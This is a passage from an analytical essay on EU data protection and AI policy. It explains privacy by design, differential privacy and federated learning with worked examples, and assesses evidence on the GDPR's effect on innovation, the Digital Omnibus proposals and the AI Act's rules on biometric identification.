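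These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. Without a comparison group, they also can't show what the companies would have done anyway. Still, the scores vary widely among companies that made similar promises, and customers had no easy way to tell which companies kept theirs. That supports the weight Hagendorff and his co-authors put on law and oversight. In Forum Privatheit's *Künstliche Intelligenz, die für Verhaltensmanipulation genutzt wird, ist besonders problematisch* (2020), Hagendorff calls on developers as well as legislators to set limits for technologies such as deepfakes.

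### Building a principle into a system

Privacy by design means building data protection into a system's architecture and default settings from the start. Users can then rely less on the operator's good intentions, because the design makes it hard for the operator to break its promises.

Article 25 of the GDPR makes this a legal duty. An organisation must take suitable technical and organisational measures both when planning the processing and while carrying it out. It may take into account the state of the art, the cost, the purpose and the risk to people. By default, it may process only the data it needs for each specific purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. Organisations that breach the article risk fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

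To draw up training plans, the company behind a hypothetical running app needs to know how far each user runs, but not where. Under the principle of data minimisation, the phone calculates the distance and sends only the number of kilometres. The company then has no map of users' homes and habits that it could sell or lose to a hacker. With a protective default, nobody else can see a new profile until the user decides otherwise, which matters because many people never change their settings.

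Hagendorff and colleagues apply the same duties to AI. They want personal data to stay on the user's device or at least on European servers, and they want technical controls that let people understand the basis of the processing, change the settings and have data deleted. They also ask for safeguards to stop a system that keeps learning after its release from getting around its original data protection measures. That request looked speculative in 2020, but less so now that agents act on their own for long periods. *Recommended action for “trustworthy AI”*, Fraunhofer ISI's press release on the policy paper, concedes that complete transparency and control of AI are neither possible nor realistic, and asks only that people be able to understand the logic of a decision.

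Article 25 does not specify how engineers should achieve any of this. Keber considers it so abstract that, four years after it took effect, companies still didn't know exactly how to apply it. Engineers can fill in some of the missing detail with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an organisation use data while revealing less about individuals.

### Differential privacy

Suppose the running app's company wants to know how many of its users have a heart condition. It could ask them, but then it would hold a list of heart patients. Differential privacy adds randomness so that the company can learn the total while limiting what anyone can learn from one person's answer.

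In the simplest version, the phone tosses a virtual coin before answering. If it lands heads, the phone sends the true answer. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A user with the condition therefore has a 75% chance of sending "yes", and a user without it has a 25% chance.

If 1,000 of the 10,000 users have the condition, the company can expect 750 "yes" answers from them and 2,250 from the other 9,000, or 3,000 in total. If nobody were ill, it would expect 2,500. The company knows the coin's odds, so it knows that each ill user raises the expected total by half an answer, and it can estimate from the 500 extra answers that 1,000 users are ill. Yet three quarters of the people who sent "yes" are healthy, and nobody can tell from a single answer whether that user is ill.

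The general definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. In the coin example, the largest ratio is 75% to 25%, or 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The protection weakens with repetition. If the app asks the same question in four separate weeks and tosses new coins each time, the ratio can reach 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and four "yes" answers in a row are strong evidence of illness.

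The randomness also makes the estimate less accurate. With 10,000 users, the estimate of 1,000 will typically be off by about 87, which is tolerable. With 100 users, of whom 10 are ill, it will typically be off by about nine, which makes it useless. The noise therefore affects estimates for small groups most, such as people with a rare disease. The company could get a much better estimate by collecting the true answers and adding noise only to the published total, with a typical error of between one and two people for the same ε. But users would then have to trust the company with their true answers, which the coin was meant to avoid.

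### Federated learning

Now suppose the company wants to train a model that recognises irregular heartbeats. Normally it would collect everyone's heart-rate recordings on its own servers. In federated learning, the recordings stay on the phones, and the company sends some of those phones a copy of the current model. Each phone trains its copy on its own recordings and returns only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does. The server averages these changes, usually giving more weight to phones with more data, and sends out the improved model for the next round.

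If a phone with 100 recordings arrives at 0.60 for one parameter and a phone with 300 recordings arrives at 0.52, the weighted average is (100 × 0.60 + 300 × 0.52) / 400 = 0.54. Both phones start the next round from that value. A real model has thousands to billions of parameters, and the process may take hundreds of rounds.

This fits the policy paper's preference for local storage, but keeping data on the phone doesn't make them secret. The changes depend on the recordings, and researchers have reconstructed training images from similar changes. The company can reduce the risk with encryption that reveals only the sum of many phones' changes to the server. It can also add differential privacy, though this again makes the model somewhat less accurate. Training is also harder when phones hold very different data, because an average over mostly young runners may work badly for an older one.

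### Where design is not enough

These techniques only help if they are installed, and the organisation that would have to pay for them often earns money from the data it would give up. According to Friedewald and colleagues, the large infrastructure providers owe their economic success mainly to processing their users' data, and many follow their own contract terms even where these contradict European law. Fines may change that incentive, but Article 25 allows an organisation to weigh the cost of a measure, so a reluctant one can argue that the measure is too expensive.

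As with impact assessments, the duty to apply privacy by design falls on the organisation that uses a system. The GDPR only encourages manufacturers to design their products that way. In a 2018 press release, Forum Privatheit praised the planned ePrivacy Regulation, an EU law on electronic communications, for covering manufacturers as well, but the Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. Forum Privatheit also complained in the press release that Germany was adapting more than 140 laws to the GDPR's wording without spelling out what privacy by design required in any of their fields.

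Even a well-designed system can serve a harmful purpose. The online shop that used purchases to estimate its customers' risk of illness could have trained its model with federated learning and differential privacy, so that nobody learned much about any one customer who filled in the questionnaire. But differential privacy only limits how much one person's record can affect the model. It doesn't hide the general pattern, which the model is built to find. The shop could still apply the model to customers who never answered, and the insurer could still raise the premiums of those the model flagged.

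Preventing that requires a rule about how data are used. Hagendorff and his co-authors would extend purpose limitation, the principle that ties data to a stated purpose, to behavioural data that don't directly identify anyone. They would also have legislation define the purpose for each technology as concretely as possible, so that the company can't choose one broad enough to cover any later use. Under this rule, the shop might still use its questionnaire to decide which products to stock, but it could not turn the result into a list for the insurer.

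## How EU law should balance innovation and fundamental rights

A rule that stops the online shop from passing its list to the insurer protects 3,600 customers but blocks a profitable new product. Few people would miss that product, but companies complain that EU data protection law also blocks harmless or useful ones. Friedewald co-wrote a policy paper on the subject in 2018 and presented another to the press in 2026 as coordinator of Plattform Privatheit.

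### The demands of 2018

*Datenschutz stärken, Innovationen ermöglichen* ("Strengthen data protection, enable innovation") appeared in March 2018, two months before the GDPR began to apply. Its 13 authors, with Roßnagel first and Friedewald twelfth, examined the digital plans of Germany's incoming coalition government. They rejected the common claim that strict data protection holds back the economy, because researchers had hardly studied it. They conceded that very strict rules can make companies less competitive, but argued that high standards can also push companies to find new solutions and compete on quality rather than price. Both effects are plausible, and in 2018 nobody had the data to say which was larger.

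Roßnagel and colleagues mainly criticized the GDPR for being too general. It applies the same abstract principles to every kind of processing and does not specifically address AI, search engines, social networks or connected devices. As a result, investors can't tell what the law allows, and authorities find it hard to enforce. They therefore wanted rules for specific risks, which would give companies more certainty and people better protection.

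They applied the same reasoning to the planned ePrivacy Regulation. Companies wanted permission to use communications data whenever their interests outweighed those of users. The 13 authors preferred requiring companies to ask users first, because nobody can be sure how a court will weigh the interests.

Several other demands concerned institutions:

- An "innovation board", which the coalition wanted the EU to set up, should work scientifically and not be dominated by established industries, since newcomers have less lobbying power.
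- Data protection authorities should have enough money and staff to advise start-ups.
- Large platforms should let users take their data elsewhere and should work with competing services.
- Germany should make more use of the clauses that let member states add their own rules to the GDPR.
- The government should not rely on Privacy Shield, an agreement on data transfers to the United States, until the US had met its obligations.

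The warning about Privacy Shield was justified, as the EU's Court of Justice struck the agreement down in 2020. The demand for more German rules is harder to defend now. If every member state adds its own rules, a company operating in ten countries has more law to learn, and the network's 2026 paper lists differences between national rules among the main problems.

### The claim of 2026

The policy paper *Innovation, Wettbewerb und Werteorientierung* ("Innovation, competition and value orientation") reviews research on whether the GDPR holds back innovation. According to Fraunhofer ISI's press release, *Innovation und Datenschutz* (2026), the research shows neither that data protection generally prevents innovation nor that high standards automatically bring a competitive advantage. The effects depend on the industry, the size of the company and the type of innovation. Small and young companies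 often face high bureaucratic hurdles. The paper also argues that success depends more on the quality of the data, exclusive access to them and the ability to use them than on having a lot of data.

The news agency dpa-AFX, the technology site heise online and the newspaper Rhein-Zeitung reported a stronger claim on 17 September 2026, all under the headline "Studie: Datenschutz macht Europa wettbewerbsfähiger" ("Study: data protection makes Europe more competitive"). The dpa-AFX story opens with a weaker claim than its headline, that dismantling data protection standards is not a suitable way to make Europe more competitive. That can be true even if the standards bring no advantage.

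Friedewald's statements in the release are more cautious than the headline. He says the "Brussels effect" is real, meaning that European data protection standards serve as a benchmark elsewhere. But he says the extra work falls mainly on the small and medium-sized companies that dominate Europe's economy. One would expect this when the cost of compliance grows more slowly than the company. Suppose a system for recording consent and deleting data costs a firm with €2 million in annual sales €40,000, or 2% of its sales. A firm with €2 billion in sales would pay only 0.1%, even if its system were 50 times as expensive.

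He adds that large international corporations can strengthen their position further by buying innovative providers of privacy technology. Public funding for such providers would not prevent this, because corporations can also buy publicly funded start-ups. Competition authorities would have to review the purchases.

Friedewald also rejects the idea that Europe must choose between data protection and innovation. His priorities, in idw's English version, are "Legal certainty, practical procedures and implementing existing regulations in an innovation-friendly way". The policy paper likewise attributes many of the difficulties less to the GDPR itself than to differing interpretations, a lack of harmonisation and slow procedures, especially across borders.

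### A less favourable reading of the evidence

Nicholas Martin, a colleague of Friedewald's at Fraunhofer ISI who co-wrote the 2018 paper with 12 others, has reached a harsher conclusion. *Innovation and the GDPR*, which he and von Grafenstein published in February 2026, also reviews the economic research. They conclude that the GDPR is, on balance, having a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe, though they had expected to find modest effects at most. They stress that rigorous studies are scarce and that some of the best-known ones have serious flaws.

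The most informative numbers come from a 2019 survey of German companies by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. In it, 35% of companies said the GDPR had complicated innovation, fewer than 5% said it had made innovation easier, and 40% saw no effect. The share reporting negative effects ranged from about 40% to 59% across finance and insurance, media, and professional services. In information and communication technology it was about 35%, but about 15% of companies there reported positive effects.

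Researchers then used the ZEW data to estimate the GDPR's actual effect by comparing companies that reported being affected by it with companies that did not, before and after 2018. To use invented numbers, if new products fell from 10% to 8% of sales in the affected companies and from 10% to 9% in the others, the researchers would attribute one percentage point of the fall to the GDPR.

They found no negative effect on total innovation output up to 2020, but the type of innovation changed. Sales from incremental innovations, which are new to the company but not to the market, rose by 1.8%, while sales from radical innovations, which nobody had offered before, fell by 0.9%. Much of the shift came from smaller and younger companies and from companies in services and knowledge-intensive industries.

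These results fit the policy paper's claim that effects vary by industry, size and type of innovation, but they are hard to interpret. The GDPR may have forced companies to tidy up their data, which showed them how to improve existing products. Alternatively, as Martin and von Grafenstein suggest, companies may have redesigned products to comply with the law and recorded the changes as innovations, although customers would not pay more for them. Their explanation better accounts for why even companies that said the GDPR obstructed innovation sold 1.6% more incremental innovations. One weakness of the study is that the companies themselves reported whether the GDPR affected them.

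Patents show a similar pattern. In another study that Martin and von Grafenstein discuss, companies researched and patented more technology for complying with the GDPR, but the total number of new patents did not change. Much of the new compliance software industry seems to have developed in America, so European companies have done little to fill the market the GDPR created. That is a bigger problem for the idea that data protection is a European advantage than the takeovers Friedewald describes.

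So the measured effects across the whole economy are small, and the harsher verdict depends partly on companies' own reports. That verdict does not contradict the policy paper outright, because an effect can vary by industry and still be negative on average. But a government deciding whether to change the law also needs to know the average, and "neither a barrier nor an advantage" suggests that it is zero.

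### What companies report

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, publishes the most quoted figures. In September, its *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026) reported that nine in ten companies want a reform of the GDPR and of data protection supervision. It also reported that documentation duties cause the most work and that data protection hinders the use of AI in half of the companies. Bitkom's *Datenschutz stoppt Innovationen in 6 von 10 Unternehmen* (2026) ("Data protection stops innovations in six out of ten companies"), published on 30 November, reported that four in ten companies had abandoned innovation plans several times or often. Nearly half said the GDPR kept them from using innovations available abroad.

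Bitkom has surveyed companies about failed innovation projects every year since 2019. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, it asks whether the GDPR caused projects to fail, or kept companies from starting any, in the previous 12 months. The share reporting this was 14% in 2019 and has ranged from 56% to 100% since 2020. Martin and von Grafenstein worry that the numbers are rising and suggest that the effects took time to appear. That delay may explain some of the increase, but a result of 100% in any year is hard to believe. If the 2026 question is comparable, that year's result of six in ten is near the bottom of the range.

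Survey results on AI also depend on who runs the survey and which companies they ask. In 2024, 52% of companies in Bitkom's survey said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, and 44% said it provided legal certainty. That year, 24% of companies in Germany's information economy told ZEW that the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI.

Self-reports are good evidence that managers find the law burdensome, and they can show which duties cause the most trouble. But they don't establish how much a cancelled project would have been worth, or whether it would have failed anyway for lack of money or customers. Managers also find it easier to blame a law than to admit that their idea was poor. The surveys don't distinguish cancelled projects that would have benefited society from those that would have harmed it. If the shop had followed a lawyer's advice not to sell the list to the insurer, it could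 truthfully have told Bitkom that data protection had stopped an innovation.

Bitkom also has an interest in the answer, as it wants the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of changes to EU digital law, to make room for data-based innovation. By contrast, *Privacy that powers the European data economy*, from the European consumer federation BEUC, presents a study by the consultancy Assembly Research and calls strong enforcement of the GDPR an economic asset for companies. BEUC is no more neutral than Bitkom, an industry association. The ZEW estimates deserve more weight than either group's figures, although they stop in 2020, before generative AI.

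### The proposals and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, but its changes to the GDPR are not yet law. In slides for Munich's chamber of commerce, the law professor Boris Paal (2026) expected the final negotiations between the European Parliament, the member states' governments and the Commission to take place in the first quarter of 2027. The table compares the Commission's original proposal with recommendations from the network's 2026 policy paper.

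| Policy paper | Commission's proposal of November 2025 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Use the research privilege consistently and expand it selectively | Defines scientific research broadly, including research with a commercial aim, and eases later use of data for it | Same direction, but the Commission's version could be much wider |
| Support privacy-enhancing technologies | Would clarify when data without names stop being personal data for the company that receives them | Partial, since clearer rules are not funding |
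| Reduce the burden on small and medium-sized companies according to risk | Would limit reports of data breaches to high-risk cases and create EU-wide lists of processing that needs an impact assessment | Based on risk, but the relief goes to large companies too |
| Expand regulatory sandboxes | Would add a sandbox for AI at EU level | Close |
| Judge innovations more by their long-term effects on society | No equivalent | None |

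The GDPR's research privilege is a set of exceptions for scientific research. It relaxes purpose limitation, so a hospital that took X-rays to treat patients may use them in research on detecting fractures if it has a legal basis and safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. The hospital may also keep the data longer, and the law can restrict patients' rights where exercising them would seriously impair the research. But member states can set their own conditions, so a German hospital and a French one working on the same model may need different legal advice. The policy paper's demand for "legal certainty instead of legal freedom" makes sense because researchers lose time even when everything they plan is legal.

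Expanding the privilege is riskier. If research with a commercial aim qualifies, the shop might describe its model of customers' illnesses as research. The Commission's definition also requires that research contribute to knowledge and follow ethical standards, which should exclude the most obvious abuses. It would do less to stop a company from later reusing a medical model for something else, which is Mühlhoff's worry. A wider privilege should therefore come with a ban on such reuse.

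A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product under the supervision and guidance of the authorities. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one for AI. A company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face fines for breaches during the test, though it remains liable for damage. Sandboxes could help with a problem in impact assessment, where the care home has to judge a camera that somebody else designed. The manufacturer could test the camera's fall detection with a regulator while it can still change the design. Sandboxes have few places, however, so most companies would benefit only if the authorities published what they learned.

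Relief for small companies needs to be risk-based. A bakery with a list of regular customers and a start-up with the location data of two million phones may both have ten employees. Exempting the bakery from paperwork would do its customers little harm, but an exemption based on size alone would also cover the start-up.

The Commission did not follow that advice about long-term effects in its own proposal. *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein* (Turki, 2026) reports that it proposed the Omnibus without a comprehensive impact assessment. The European Trade Union Institute has since examined the likely consequences and concluded that the changes would weaken employees' data protection rights. For example, the Commission would let organisations refuse access requests made for a purpose other than protecting the person's data, which it considers abusive. An employer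 might then refuse to give a driver the records of her working hours for a wage dispute.

### Personal data and AI training

The most disputed changes do not correspond to any of these recommendations. The first concerns the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, data would not be personal for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the people in it, even if another company could identify them. The Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in 2025. If the shop replaced its customers' names with numbers, kept the key and sent the purchase records to an analytics firm, the firm could build its model of who is probably ill without being subject to the GDPR. That would widen the legal gap on inferences about groups that Friedewald and Roßnagel described in 2022.

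The second change would confirm that a company may train AI on personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. The company would have to limit the data it uses, inform people and let anyone object without giving reasons. This would give developers some certainty. But the right to object is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a company has copied her old forum posts. The clause also relies on the kind of case-by-case weighing of interests that Friedewald and his 12 co-authors criticised in 2018. By their reasoning, a specific rule stating which data developers may use, and for which kinds of model, would be better for both developers and the people whose data they use.

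Friedewald does not mention the Digital Omnibus in either of his statements in the 2026 press release. His emphasis on implementing existing rules suggests he has little enthusiasm for rewriting the GDPR. But Roßnagel and Geminn, who are part of his network, propose their own amendments to it in *Moving Data Protection Forward*, a policy paper he co-edited.

Martin and von Grafenstein take the opposite position to the 2018 paper. They want a reform that makes it easier to collect, use and share data, and they would often leave the harms of digital technology to other laws. The idea has some appeal, since a ban on the insurer's surcharge would be one such law. But these laws would have to be in place before the GDPR was loosened, or people would lose protection in the meantime.

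Martin and von Grafenstein also supply good evidence for Friedewald's point about procedures. The GDPR already offers codes of conduct and certificates to reduce legal uncertainty, particularly for small companies, but the authorities have made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone uses them. Simplifying them would not require weaker rights. Germany's data protection authorities take a similar view in a resolution of March 2026, which calls for EU digital laws to fit together better while keeping protection equivalent (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026). They expect only selective improvements from the GDPR changes they propose in it, and call for further steps.

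### Biometric identification in the AI Act

Lawmakers also had to decide in the AI Act how much to permit for the sake of a useful technology. The hardest case was facial recognition. In the 2022 volume that Friedewald co-edited, Schindler and Schomberg criticised the Commission's draft for containing too many exceptions for biometric identification. The draft banned the police from identifying people remotely in real time in public places, except to find certain victims and missing children, prevent attacks and pursue suspects in serious crimes.

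The final Act keeps all three exceptions. The police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking and sexual exploitation, to avert a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the draft. A member state must first pass a law permitting this. The police then need approval from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

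These conditions make abuse harder, but Schindler and Schomberg's criticism still largely applies. The ban covers only live identification by or for the police. If officers run recorded video through the same software a day later, the Act treats the system as high-risk and generally requires approval within 48 hours. They need no approval for the first identification of a suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. The Aargau and St. Gallen forces would probably rely on this exception if the Act bound them. The ban also doesn't cover a stadium operator that scans visitors' faces, though the GDPR restricts such scanning.

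In other respects the Act is close to what Friedewald and his five co-authors recommended in the 2022 Swiss study. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. They had wanted a ban on its use with job applicants and a moratorium in other sensitive areas. The Act does not ban smart glasses that covertly identify passers-by, but it prohibits AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras, and such glasses would probably need a database of this kind.

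The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 for most of the rules on high-risk systems, including those for searching recorded video. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing these rules to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It also proposed replacing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with mere encouragement from the Commission and member states. DFN's *Infobrief Recht 2 2026* (2026), a legal newsletter for German universities, sees no clear benefit in that change.

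Friedewald's only known comment on the final Act is the criticism he co-wrote in 2025 of its focus on single products. He appears not to have commented publicly on its biometric rules or the proposed delay.
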